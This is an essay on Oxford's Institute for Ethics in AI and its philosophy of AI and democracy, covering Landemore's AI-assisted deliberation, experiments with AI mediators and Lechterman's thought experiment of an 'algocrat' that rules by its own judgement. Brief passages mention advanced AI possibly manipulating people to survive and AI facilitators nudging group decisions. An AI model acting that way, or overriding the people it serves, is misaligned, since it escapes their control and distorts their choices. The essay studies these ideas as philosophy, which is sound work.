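# AI, Democracy and Political Philosophy at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

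## The Institute, its people and its questions about democracy

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute at the University of Oxford that studies the moral and political questions artificial intelligence (AI) raises. It is part of the Faculty of Philosophy and has its offices in the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. *About the Institute* says its aim is to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics forty years ago.

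The Institute began with a gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. In June 2019 Oxford announced that he was giving the university £150 million, chiefly for a building that would bring nearly all its humanities departments together for the first time. The plan also included the Institute. Further gifts have since raised his total support to £185 million, according to the Humanities Division's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford*.

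Oxford announced the Institute's first academic team in 2020. *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, a notice from TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, introduces the seven philosophers. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, came from King's College London to be the first director. Carissa Véliz, who writes on privacy, and Milo Phillips-Brown became associate professors. Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman took postdoctoral fellowships, and the other two members were doctoral students.

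Tasioulas was thinking about democracy from the start. He said in 2020 that AI regulation was ultimately a matter for democratic decision, and that experts in ethics could improve the debate by supplying arguments. Two years later, in *Interview with John Tasioulas* on the Blog of the APA, he added that philosophers have no political authority to settle such questions. He said real success for the Institute would mean contributing in some way to a "genuine democratic culture", in which free and equal citizens deliberate about the common good.

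### The 2021 launch

The Institute held its public launch online on 16 February 2021, under the title "AI in a Democratic Culture". Tasioulas chaired a panel of three. Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher, was then on the faculty of Apple University, the company's internal training school. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, had just published *Open Democracy*, in which she argues for choosing some representatives by lot. She joined the panel late, after Alondra Nelson took a post in the Biden administration, according to TORCH's *LAUNCH of the Institute for Ethics in AI*. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, had led the original proposal for the Institute.

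The University of Oxford's *Public event on AI and democracy marks launch of the Institute* lists four questions for the panel. How can AI improve public decisions without taking over people's own reasoning? Can it make more radical forms of political participation possible? Do AI and the large companies that deploy it threaten the quality of public reasoning on which democracy relies? And how can AI serve public goods, such as protection from Covid-19, while respecting individual rights?

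People connected with the Institute have taken up versions of these questions in later work, though they share no doctrine. Landemore has proposed that AI could allow very large numbers of citizens to take part in political deliberation. Lechterman has imagined an AI system that governs well and asked whether it would have any right to govern. Eggert, Tasioulas and Lazar have asked who must answer for the power that people exercise through algorithms.

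### The people and their posts

Three of these five authors worked at the Institute, and the other two have held honorary fellowships while employed elsewhere. Lechterman left for IE University in Spain in 2022, and the university's page *Theodore Lechterman* lists a second book, on AI and the future of democracy, as under contract. Linda Eggert, who works on the ethics of harm, rescue and compensation, was an early-career fellow at Oxford before she joined Stanford. The courses listed on Stanford University's page *Linda Eggert* begin in the 2025–26 academic year.

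Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI, spent a term in Oxford as a visiting fellow and led a network on philosophy, AI and society that linked the Institute with five other universities. He accepted a post at Johns Hopkins in 2026 (Leiter Reports, *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy*, 2026). Landemore lists her Oxford title as Distinguished Research Fellow on her own website. The Institute's *Research Associates*, an undated list of honorary affiliates, includes Lazar and Eggert but not her.

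| Name | Role at the Institute | Dates | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Tasioulas | First director | From October 2020; had stepped down by November 2025 | Returned to Australia |
| Ted Lechterman | Postdoctoral research fellow | 2020–2022 | Assistant Professor and UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics and Governance, IE University |
| Linda Eggert | Early Career Fellow; later an honorary Research Associate | At Oxford by November 2022; in post in June 2024 | Assistant Professor of Philosophy, Stanford |
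| Hélène Landemore | Launch speaker; Distinguished Research Fellow | February 2021 (launch); a fellow as of April 2026 | Damon Wells '58 Professor of Political Science, Yale |
| Seth Lazar | Visiting fellow; Distinguished Research Fellow | Early 2023 (visit) | Professor, Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy |

Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession, reported Tasioulas's departure. The Institute's director is now Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works where ethics and the philosophy of mind overlap. Oxford first appointed him as interim director for twelve months, but by August 2026 the Institute's *Institute team* page listed him as director, without "interim". The page listed none of the five authors in the table.

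No post on that page had political philosophy in its title either. In 2021 the University said the Institute would soon recruit in "AI and political philosophy". By late 2022 Tasioulas expected the last of its five permanent academic posts to go to political science or law, and the team now has a professor of law and AI regulation, Ignacio Cofone. Democracy is the first subject listed in the Institute's *Key themes*, but it is missing from a similar list in the Institute's main description of itself.

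The Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in outside experts to work on practical projects, is the nearest the Institute has to a current programme on democracy. Its fellows in October 2026 included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who works on digital democracy; Marietje Schaake, who studies the unchecked power of technology and its effect on democracy; and the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, who wants workers to share in electing those who run their firms. The programme covers AI ethics generally, though, including art, elder care and humanitarian aid.

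### Legitimacy, deliberation and the value of democracy

The launch questions touch on several ideas that political philosophers distinguish. *Legitimacy* is the moral right of a government or procedure to make binding decisions. A decision can be good without being legitimate. Suppose one resident of a block of flats orders a new roof and bills the neighbours. Even if the roof is sound and the price is fair, the neighbours can object that nobody gave the resident the right to spend their money. A committee they had all elected might choose a worse roofer and still bind them to pay. Acceptance does not establish legitimacy either, since the neighbours may pay the resident's bill to avoid a quarrel.

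How much weight legitimacy should carry is disputed. Rivers's *Write Up* describes an Institute workshop in June 2024 where Tasioulas told Landemore that deliberative democracy had a lot going for it "even before we get to legitimacy", and asked why she emphasised legitimacy so much. He offered this as a friendly challenge, since her proposals might reach further if they depended less on legitimacy. His point was that a public discussion could inform people, or show them respect, without giving anyone a right to rule.

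*Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons among people treated as equals, meant to settle what they should do together. *Aggregation* combines people's existing preferences into one result, as voting does, without requiring them to reason together. Five friends choosing a restaurant can each write down a name and go to the one named most often. If they talk first, they might learn that one of them cannot eat shellfish and another cannot afford the steakhouse, and some might change their preferences before they vote.

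Cohen puts deliberation at the centre of democracy. He thinks a genuinely democratic politics needs equality among citizens, a public idea of the general good, and public deliberation aimed at promoting it. Lechterman's "democracy bot", which he described to Clark in *The Man with the Rawlsian Tattoo*, shows how far AI might take democracy away from deliberation. Each citizen downloads software that works out their political preferences from surveys, social media and shopping habits. Once the citizen approves the resulting profile, the system combines it with everyone else's to answer questions of law and policy in real time. In the best version, citizens can argue with their own bot before approving the profile, but they need never argue with one another, so the system still only aggregates their preferences. Lechterman does not endorse the scheme, but uses it to ask why people value democracy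 at all.

One answer to that question is *instrumentalism*, the view that democracy is justified by the results it tends to produce. *Non-instrumentalism* is the view that democracy has value apart from its results, for example as a form of equality or self-government. Singers in a choir that elects its conductor could defend the practice on the grounds that they are good judges of conductors, but that argument would fail if an outside expert had a better record of choosing them. They could also argue, instead or as well, that each singer should have an equal say in who leads them, and the expert's record would not affect that argument.

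Both kinds of argument had proponents at the launch. Landemore's earlier book *Democratic Reason* (2013) makes an instrumental argument for democracy on epistemic grounds, defending it by its capacity to reach sound decisions. Tasioulas, in his statement for the launch, called the use of reason by individuals and whole societies to reach decisions an essential part of human dignity. If he is right, a machine that made good decisions on people's behalf could still diminish their dignity.

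### The dispute over the gift

The Institute's funding raised a question of legitimacy before it had appointed anyone. In September 2019 a group of academics, students, councillors and local organisations published an open letter against the donation that funded it. The student newspaper Cherwell counted 42 signatories in *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest*, and the Yale Daily News later counted 94, including 23 faculty members. They objected mainly to the source of the money, accusing Blackstone of worsening the housing crisis and contributing to deforestation in the Amazon. Blackstone said the accusations were false.

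Some of the criticism was about Schwarzman's influence. The signatories wrote that Oxford was "already cleaving to Schwarzman's preferences". Tom White, a member of the campaign, said in Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action* that Schwarzman gave to universities to burnish his ego and further his political influence. Schwarzman had chaired a policy forum for President Trump in 2016 and 2017. The objection is awkward for an institute that would study power over public life, because someone who holds a good deal of that power should not be able to shape the research by paying for it.

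The University replied that its policies forbid gifts, including this one, to influence "academic freedom or content". Its Committee to Review Donations had approved Schwarzman after checks on ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and the University's Council had also given its approval. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked whether critics really thought Oxford should turn down "the biggest gift in modern times", which would support the work of hundreds of academics and thousands of students.

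Richardson answered the critics on results, but they were also asking about procedure. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Jacob (2019), writing as a member of one of the groups that signed the letter, reported that a non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations and that the University would not publish the committee's findings. The University said that disclosure would deter donors and put Oxford at a disadvantage against competing institutions. The campaigners wanted an elected body of faculty, students, staff, alumni and local representatives to review fundraising. The University could fairly say that it had followed its own rules, but its members had no way to examine the reasoning, which weakens its reply to the critics' questions about procedure.

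The University's case is stronger on academic freedom. Tasioulas said in 2022 that the Institute's members did not depend on "soft money", meaning short-term funding, but held established posts that left them free to pursue what interested them. A professor with such a post can risk displeasing a donor, but a postdoctoral fellow has less security, and Lechterman and Eggert both held early-career posts.

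Private money has also supported later work. The Daily Nous article *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported that the Cosmos Institute, founded by an AI entrepreneur, was paying for a new laboratory under the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus. That laboratory is now part of the Institute for Ethics in AI. According to RUSI's *John Tasioulas*, Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, has funded Tasioulas and Landemore's joint project on a humanistic ethics of AI. Such funding makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the Institute's research is completely independent of pressure from Big Tech, as Véliz hoped in 2020, though it doesn't prove that a funder changed a conclusion.

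### *The Tyranny of Generosity*

Lechterman, one of the Institute's first fellows, made a general argument about gifts of this kind in *The Tyranny of Generosity*, published in 2022 while he was still a fellow. He accepts that donors can be sincerely generous but argues that their gifts may still conflict with democracy. In his view, philanthropy can let private individuals decide public matters that should be decided collectively. It can give the rich more say than people with less. Through foundations, trusts and bequests, it can also let the dead control how later generations use resources.

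One chapter applies the argument to effective altruism, the movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. Lechterman shares many of its conclusions and welcomes its use of evidence, but he worries about donors' power. Clark illustrates this with a donor who pays for mosquito nets in a country in sub-Saharan Africa. The nets may work very well, but other measures might work too. As in the roof example, the donor has made the choice without giving the people affected a say, though here they are not billed. The recipients then depend on the donor's continued goodwill.

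That difference is the best reply available to defenders of philanthropy, because a donor commands no one and a community can refuse a gift. Lechterman thinks private giving is appropriate in emergencies such as a pandemic, for which no government can prepare fully. But he objects when governments rely on donors and stop investing in public services.

Lechterman did not discuss Schwarzman in his interview with Clark, but his argument applies fairly directly to Oxford. The University had talked about a humanities building for more than a decade without the money to build one, and by Blackstone's account Oxford approached Schwarzman, so he did not impose the project. Still, a university that can carry out only the plans a donor likes has given the donor part of the choice about what to build and study, even if every researcher is free to write what they think. Lechterman's book is some evidence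 that the Institute's researchers did have that freedom, since he held a fellowship there when it was published.

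## Can AI let millions of citizens deliberate?

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Landemore drafted *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, which takes up the launch question about more radical participation. Her answer in the abstract of the published chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, is "a qualified yes".

Landemore's problem starts from the view, held by deliberative democrats, that laws are legitimate only if they come out of public deliberation among free and equal people. Deliberative democrats also think this deliberation has to include every member of the political community. Yet deliberation seems to work only in small groups. Landemore puts the limit between a few dozen and a few hundred people, beyond which a smaller body, usually of elected representatives, has to deliberate for everyone else. If all three claims are true,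 no large country has fully legitimate laws.

Theorists disagree about which claim to give up. James Fishkin, who runs "deliberative polls" with random samples of citizens, accepts that good deliberation means giving up mass participation. Cristina Lafont refuses to give it up because she thinks democratisation requires it. Landemore focuses on the claim about size and hopes technology can raise the limit on how many people can deliberate together. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) describes a similar hope in revolutionary France, where a philosopher thought the optical telegraph might make self-rule possible in a large republic.

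### Cohen's ideal and Habermas's two tracks

Landemore wants to rescue the ideal that Cohen described in 1989, a democracy whose citizens justify the terms of their association to one another through public argument among equals. Cohen's early account did not include representatives or limit the argument to a smaller group.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that a whole society could not work like this, because democratic procedure always depends on a background that it cannot regulate. Landemore thinks he also found it undesirable, because people should be free to associate and form their own concerns without political pressure.

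Habermas therefore divided public life into two tracks. The formal track consists of parliaments, courts and agencies, whose members argue under rules that give each an equal hearing and then decide by majority. The other track is the "wild" conversation of newspapers, associations and coffee shops, which raises the problems and ideas that the formal bodies then consider. The media, parties and public opinion connect the two tracks, letting some ideas through and holding others back.

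Landemore asks why anyone should trust the wild conversation to produce a fair agenda. Powerful people can dominate it, some people never get a hearing, and officials may shape public opinion more than it shapes them. Habermas concedes that the informal sphere is more open to distortion by unequal power, but he thinks unrestricted communication is worth the risk. Landemore finds little in his work to support that judgement. She also blames the gap between public priorities and policy for Brexit, the Trump vote and France's Yellow Vest protests. That diagnosis is somewhat hasty, since those events had many causes, but her objection to Habermas doesn't depend on it.

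She proposes a third track between his two, where large numbers of citizens would deliberate under fair rules and set the agenda. The formal bodies would still make the decisions.

A simpler use of AI would skip deliberation. In 2009, Martin Hilbert suggested that citizens could write out their political views and an AI could combine them into a platform for politicians to carry out. Landemore agrees that this would improve on opinion polls, but she rejects it as a substitute for deliberation because citizens wouldn't have to give each other reasons, and on her theory legitimacy comes from exchanging reasons. Lechterman's democracy bot would fail for the same reason. Landemore also classed early Google DeepMind research, on AI that builds a consensus from people's written opinions, as aggregation without deliberation.

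### The Great National Debate

France had already tried something like a third track, with very little technology. In 2019, President Macron responded to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax, with a two-month national debate on taxation, public services, the environment and democracy. People held about 10,000 local meetings of 10 to 300 people each, filled 18,847 "grievance books" in town halls and posted comments on a government website. Organisers also convened 21 assemblies of citizens drawn by lot.

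Landemore estimates that about 1.5% of the population, or about a million people, took part directly. That is the low end of her own figures, which are 500,000 at the local meetings and between 500,000 and 1.5 million online. Some of her other counts do not agree with each other. She reports 1.9 million contributions to the website, but later writes that two companies analysed 6 million. She counts 21 assemblies, then 18 a few pages later, and reports about 1,400 members, although 21 assemblies of 100 people would have had 2,100. These discrepancies hardly affect her argument, because even if 6 million different people had written in, more than nine-tenths of the country would not have taken part.

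Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented at the local meetings. The lower working class from the outskirts of cities, who had started the Yellow Vest movement, were heavily under-represented. Most participants did not deliberate, because the website gave them no way to reply to one another. The local meetings had no facilitators, and Landemore saw the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race take over. She thought the assemblies drawn by lot were the best part.

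### Two designs for mass deliberation

Landemore considers two ways of doing better. The first is Mass Online Deliberation, proposed by Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people would enter one online space, where they could make proposals, comment on them and judge them. An algorithm would group similar proposals to make them easier to navigate, and would assign jobs such as moderating to participants at random. Landemore would have AI do the moderating, editing and translating too, leaving people only to judge the proposals. She and her colleagues tried the judging stage in Finland, on a law about off-road traffic, but nobody had tested the whole design when she wrote.

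She herself prefers many rotating mini-publics, which are groups of citizens drawn by lot to deliberate on a public question. A large mini-public is called a citizens' assembly. Many assemblies would discuss the same issue, and the organisers would then reshuffle their members into new assemblies to discuss it again.

| | Mass Online Deliberation | Rotating mini-publics |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who signs up | People drawn by lot, with compulsory service or strong incentives |
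| Where they talk | One shared online space | Assemblies of 100 to 500, online or in person |
| AI's particular task | Grouping proposals into a picture anyone can take in | Spotting when discussions repeat themselves, and carrying ideas between assemblies |
| Main weakness | Unrepresentative members, shallow engagement | Cost, time and repetition |

In both designs AI could also facilitate discussions, translate, check facts and organise arguments. When Landemore wrote, Stanford's automated facilitator, "Alice", could manage groups of seven or eight people, but she thought it was closer to a smart clock than an intelligent person. In an undated interview with Democracy Technologies she described instant translation and virtual facilitators as prospects some 70 years away. Language models can already do both jobs, at least for widely spoken languages. A blogger complained in *AI-enabled deliberative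 democracy* (2022) that AI in such plans was "essentially magic". That complaint is now outdated about the machines' abilities, but it still applies to the assumption that they would be impartial.

Carrying ideas between assemblies is the most delicate of these tasks. Landemore suggests that AI could pick out ideas that spread quickly in one assembly and introduce them to others. She recognises that AI might also spread hostility to minorities this way, so she would have an ethics committee check its choices. But the committee would decide which ideas got through, which would make it the kind of sluice she criticises in Habermas.

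### How many people are enough?

Rotating people through assemblies could in principle achieve Cohen's ideal of everyone deliberating with everyone. France's 67 million people would fill 670,000 assemblies of 100. Landemore calls such a scheme "too time-consuming". Each person has 66,999,999 others to meet and can meet at most 99 in a round, so the process needs at least 676,768 rounds. If each round lasted a day and a half, as the French assemblies did, the process would take about 2,800 years without a break. Assemblies of 500, her other suggestion, would still need about 550 years. AI could do little to shorten this, because people would spend nearly all of that time talking to each other.

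So she gives up on full inclusion. Referendums count as legitimate when about half the voters turn out, and she thinks mass deliberation might likewise need only a critical mass. The French 1.5% seems too low to her and 50% seems unrealistic, but she could see a case for 10 to 15% taking part.

In France that would mean between 6.7 and 10 million people, or at least 67,000 assemblies of 100 for one round on one issue. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts just over 1,000 such processes worldwide so far. Cheap facilitation would make a real difference, because 6.7 million people meeting at once in groups of eight would need more than 800,000 facilitators.

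The 10% threshold is hard to defend. Someone who stays at home on polling day could have voted, but someone who isn't drawn in the lottery cannot join an assembly. Landemore replies that everyone would be in the lottery by default, but everyone could also be in the lottery for a single assembly of 150. If an equal chance of selection is enough for legitimacy, the other 67,000 assemblies are unnecessary, and if it isn't, including 10% of people still leaves out the other 90%.

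Her other way of setting the number is to stop when new participants no longer bring new arguments. That makes sense if the aim is to find good policies, but new arguments might run out after a few hundred people, and she admits it is unclear whether many assemblies would reach different results from one large one. A better defence might rely on spreading participation over time. If each issue involved 10% of the country and nobody served twice until everyone had served once, everyone would have taken part after ten issues, although only a tenth would have deliberated about any given law.

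The people left out also need a reason to believe that the assemblies speak for them. Landemore points to Ireland, where two-thirds of voters backed decriminalising abortion in 2018, about the same proportion as in the citizens' assembly that preceded the vote. In France, pollsters found majority support for 13 of the 14 main proposals from a later citizens' convention on the climate. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper objects that deliberation is too unpredictable for an assembly to speak for everyone else, since the same group might reach a different result if someone else spoke first.

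Landemore answers that 12 of the 18 assemblies in the Great National Debate called, apparently independently, for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. But on the regional assemblies' first night, organisers had shown them an hour of slides on the debate's provisional results. She doubts that the slides had much influence, but they still make the agreement weaker evidence than it would have been without them.

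### What experiments on AI mediation measure

The DeepMind research that Landemore mentioned in 2022 led to the Habermas Machine, which consists of two large language models. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. The other uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning statement goes to the group. The members then write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised version in the same way.

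In experiments published in 2024, groups endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and they were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave those views somewhat more weight. It is less clear whether the groups deliberated. Members wrote to the machine and never had to answer one another, which is close to the process Landemore rejected. The criticism stage, however, made them respond to a summary of what others thought. The experiments measured endorsement and agreement, but neither gives a statement authority over someone who rejects it.

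Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied live conversation instead. They put 879 people into groups of three and had each group discuss, for five minutes at a time, how to divide a budget among three charities. The money was real and totaled $7,200. One study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three models, and the other, with 675, compared two styles of AI facilitator with no facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups already agreed so closely that they had little room to improve.

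People still preferred to have a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard, but the transcripts show that members took turns no more equally with one. The facilitators also affected how groups divided the money. With one style of facilitator, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less than in groups without a facilitator. The researchers think this is partly because facilitators gave members' proposals, including unusual ones, extra weight by repeating them.

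Landemore answers the worry about bias by saying that the bias of AI facilitators and summarisers is not fundamentally different from the bias of the humans who do these jobs now. That may be true in a single room, though Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators to compare with the AI. But 67,000 human facilitators would have different biases, and some of their errors would cancel out, whereas a single model used in 67,000 assemblies could push all of them the same way. Somebody would have to check for this, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such systems.

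Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) came nearest to testing legitimacy in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They asked 181 Americans about three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. Some first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI. Some saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and could click on it to hear those people describe their experiences. Others did both or neither. Everyone then learned that the decisions had gone against them.

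People who had used the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood it better. They were also more willing to abide by it, but this difference was smaller, at 0.34, and could more easily be due to chance. The interview made people feel more heard. But the researchers had fixed the decisions in advance and chosen the profiles on the chart to match. Participants' votes had no effect on the outcome they came to trust, so the experiment measured only perceived legitimacy.

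### Who turns up, and how much they do

Self-selection is the main objection to Mass Online Deliberation. Velikanov replies that Fishkin and a colleague found few important differences between people who joined a deliberative poll and people who declined. Landemore is not persuaded, because open online projects usually attract an unrepresentative crowd, which is one of her reasons for preferring lotteries. But people can also decline a lottery invitation, and AI may give them a new reason to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They did not try the technology during the study, and people in the charity experiment liked it after using it. Still, an assembly that AI sceptics avoid would represent public opinion poorly, especially on questions about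 AI.

Landemore also worries that people in a vast online space would scroll through comments and leave the arguing to others. Faster machines don't solve this. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI can synthesise thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back, so human attention is the limit. Each person has to do more in a small group, which is a good reason to favour the rotating design despite its cost.

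### Is deliberation by lot too narrow?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a more basic objection, accusing enthusiasts for assemblies, including Landemore by name, of wanting democracy without politics. People take part in politics as members of groups with interests, it argues, and parties, unions and movements teach them to bargain. Losers accept defeat because they expect to compete again. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and dissolves doesn't build these loyalties or habits.

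This essay and Tessler and colleagues both use the example of the long public argument over an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Tessler and colleagues see the argument's length as its only serious limitation, one that AI might have reduced. The essay treats the length as part of why the process worked, because doctors, patients and donor families had to keep dealing with one another until they could compromise. Both readings are plausible, but only the essay's explains why people who disliked the result might go along with it.

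Landemore can fairly reply that parties and parliaments would still bargain over decisions if her assemblies only set the agenda. The essay itself accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. But the reply is harder to make after her more recent *Politics Without Politicians* (February 2026), which asks whether ordinary people chosen by lot could govern in place of politicians.

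Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, because people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes. They welcome AI in the informal public sphere, where it could help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Landemore's third track lies between formal decision-making and the informal public sphere. Lazar and Manuali might accept AI in an assembly that only suggests topics to parliament, but their case against letting AI summarise the assembly's discussions grows stronger as its agenda comes closer to being binding.

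### Civic AI and a global assembly

Audrey Tang has brought some of these ideas into the Institute's work as a fellow of the Accelerator Fellowship Programme. A University of Oxford (2025) podcast describes Tang's project there, on using collective intelligence to shape AI. Oxford Talks' *From Outrage to Overlap* (2026) gives the Institute as Tang's affiliation for a May 2026 lecture on "civic AI", which treats governing AI as more than writing better rules from the top. Another Oxford department hosted the lecture.

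As a minister, Tang led vTaiwan, a scheme for bringing public views into lawmaking. It used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote anonymously on other people's. Polis is good at finding unexpected agreement, and Landemore credits it with reasonable compromises on Uber and Airbnb. But its users mostly vote rather than reply to each other, so by her standard it is only a starting point for deliberation.

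Landemore and Tang have since turned to the governance of AI itself. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare if they doubt the others. Companies and countries would do better to slow down together, but each needs assurance that its rivals are slowing down too. That assurance requires inspections and a witness whom every side finds credible.

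On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* the following month, Landemore also discussed consulting the public worldwide. The ten per cent threshold she suggested for France would mean about 800 million people if applied to all of humanity. Any assembly small enough to deliberate would fall far short of that, so its authority would have to come from its independence and the fairness of the lottery.

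## Would better decisions by AI make democracy unnecessary?

Landemore hopes AI will give more citizens a part in politics. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* considers the opposite possibility, that AI might leave them with nothing to do. The chapter, published in 2024, grew out of a blog post he published in August 2021, when he was still a fellow at the Institute. He compares several ways of handing political decisions to machines and argues that each rests on a disputed view of what democracy is for.

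### Chatbots, personal bots and data

The most modest proposal is to keep elections but let AI systems run as candidates. In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and New Zealand had a similar bot called SAM. The premise is that representative democracy is sound but human politicians are its weak part, because they get tired, take bribes and don't know enough.

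Lechterman thinks this underestimates a politician's job. Besides answering voters' questions and drafting bills, politicians have to strike deals with opponents, manage staff, sit on committees and attend ceremonies. He finds it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision, though he allows that an advanced AI agent might do it better than most people. In *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI* (2023), he adds that chatbots may be biased, may reason in ways that are impossible to follow, and may be unable to take responsibility for their mistakes.

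César Hidalgo, a physicist, proposes replacing politicians with bots. Each citizen would have a personal bot that learned from their data and survey answers, and the bots would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws. The assumption is that true democracy is direct, and that representation is a stopgap for countries with too many citizens to meet in one place.

Lechterman replies that good politicians do more than process preferences. They know how legislation works, find the right experts and exercise moral judgement. Because they specialise in politics, other people are free to do work that suits them better. Politicians also have to compete for the approval of all their constituents, while direct democracy may favour people with more education and free time.

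Some of this reply is weak against bots, which would do the time-consuming work themselves and might have extensive information about legislation. The point about accountability is stronger. Suppose a woman's bot gives up the bus route she relies on in exchange for a tax cut. She can retrain the bot, but she has no representative to question about the deal or vote out.

Jamie Susskind's "data democracy" would infer what people want from data on their journeys, purchases, searches and metabolic rates, without needing to ask them. The resulting detailed picture of public opinion could supplement or replace votes. Susskind imagines politicians using it to make laws, but Lechterman points out that if politicians exist only to process preferences, a supercomputer could do that more reliably. Data democracy assumes that a government is legitimate when it satisfies people's preferences fairly, and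 that those preferences exist before any politics takes place.

Lechterman objects that behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want the government to ban them. Even an accurate system would have to decide what to do with preferences that come from ignorance or hatred. Data democracy, like Hidalgo's bots, also leaves out deliberation, and people often find out what they think by arguing.

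Tasioulas makes a similar case in *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He thinks democracy is about citizens' considered judgements of the common good, which they should form by debating as equals. He adds that democracy is also a process of deciding together, which would be missing even if a machine could read everyone's considered judgements perfectly.

Lechterman wrote before AI agents could carry out long and varied tasks by themselves. His objection to chatbot candidates depends heavily on the limits of chatbots, and so does his claim that machines lack a politician's powers of persuasion and judgement. More capable AI could also weaken his worry that personal bots would produce poor laws, and better engineering might reduce bias and opacity. His other objections don't depend on how capable the machine is. Even with a perfect record of what people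 buy, a government would not know what they think is just, and perfect bots would still relieve citizens of having to reason with one another.

### The argument for an algocrat

Algocracy, Lechterman's most radical case, is a thought experiment about an AI ruler with all the competence it could need. This "algocrat" reads everything that people have digitised, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and can correct for the biases it finds there. It knows what citizens want, but it follows its own judgement about justice and the common good and decides which preferences deserve any weight.

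The argument against democracy then runs as follows:

1. What justifies a system of government is its results, the social equality it upholds, or both.
2. An algocrat would produce much better results than a democracy.
3. An algocrat would uphold social equality at least as well as a democracy.
4. So an algocrat would have a stronger justification than a democracy.
5. So if people could build an algocrat, they would have no good reason to keep democracy.

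Some people would welcome such a conclusion. *AI democracy and the importance of asking the right questions* (2021) calls for using AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives. Lechterman presents the argument as a challenge and thinks philosophers need to justify democracy more strongly, and has since written that AI should strengthen human abilities and democratic institutions instead of replacing decision-makers on a large scale.

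### Better results

Instrumentalists, who defend democracy by its results, have to reject premise 2. They have good evidence that democracy works. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper for the Lyceum Project, cite findings that no modern democracy has had a famine and that democracies tend not to fight one another. But these findings compare democracies with other governments run by people, so they provide little evidence about how a democracy would compare with an algocrat.

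An instrumentalist can also point out that real AI systems are biased and can be hacked, or that advanced ones might manipulate people to survive. Lechterman thinks these are only reasons to wait. He argues that once these problems are solved, a consistent instrumentalist must accept that handing over power is "a moral obligation".

Citizens may have information that Lechterman's algocrat lacks, but this is an argument for consulting them, not for letting them rule. Aristotle remarked that the person who lives in a house sometimes knows more about it than the architect. But an architect can ask the residents, and the algocrat can use votes and data.

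Ober and Tasioulas offer a better reply, though they aren't responding to Lechterman. They think many moral and political questions have several acceptable answers, because people can reasonably balance values such as justice and mercy in different ways. One society might choose a more pastoral life and another a more technological one, and neither need be mistaken. On such questions, the algocrat could rule out the bad options but couldn't choose better than citizens among the good ones. This limits premise 2 but doesn't rescue instrumentalism, because if the remaining options are equally good, better results can't be the reason to let citizens choose between them.

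### Equality and the off switch

Many non-instrumentalists value democracy because it treats people as social equals. They argue that giving some people more political power than others implies that those people are wiser or matter more. Democracy rejects that ranking by giving everyone an equal share of power.

Lechterman doubts that this objection defeats the case for an algocrat. A dictator lives among his subjects and enjoys privileges they lack, but the algocrat is not a person and has no social position. Nobody would doubt its superior intellect, and it would rank no citizen above another. If all citizens equally lack power, the egalitarian seems to have no complaint.

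That depends on nobody controlling the machine. People have to build the algocrat, own and repair its computers, and supply the electricity. Lechterman stipulates that it follows its own judgement, and the argument assumes that its makers have solved hacking and manipulation, so these people wouldn't dictate its decisions, but they could still have power over it. If one company could switch off the government, everyone else would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with that company, even if it never made a threat.

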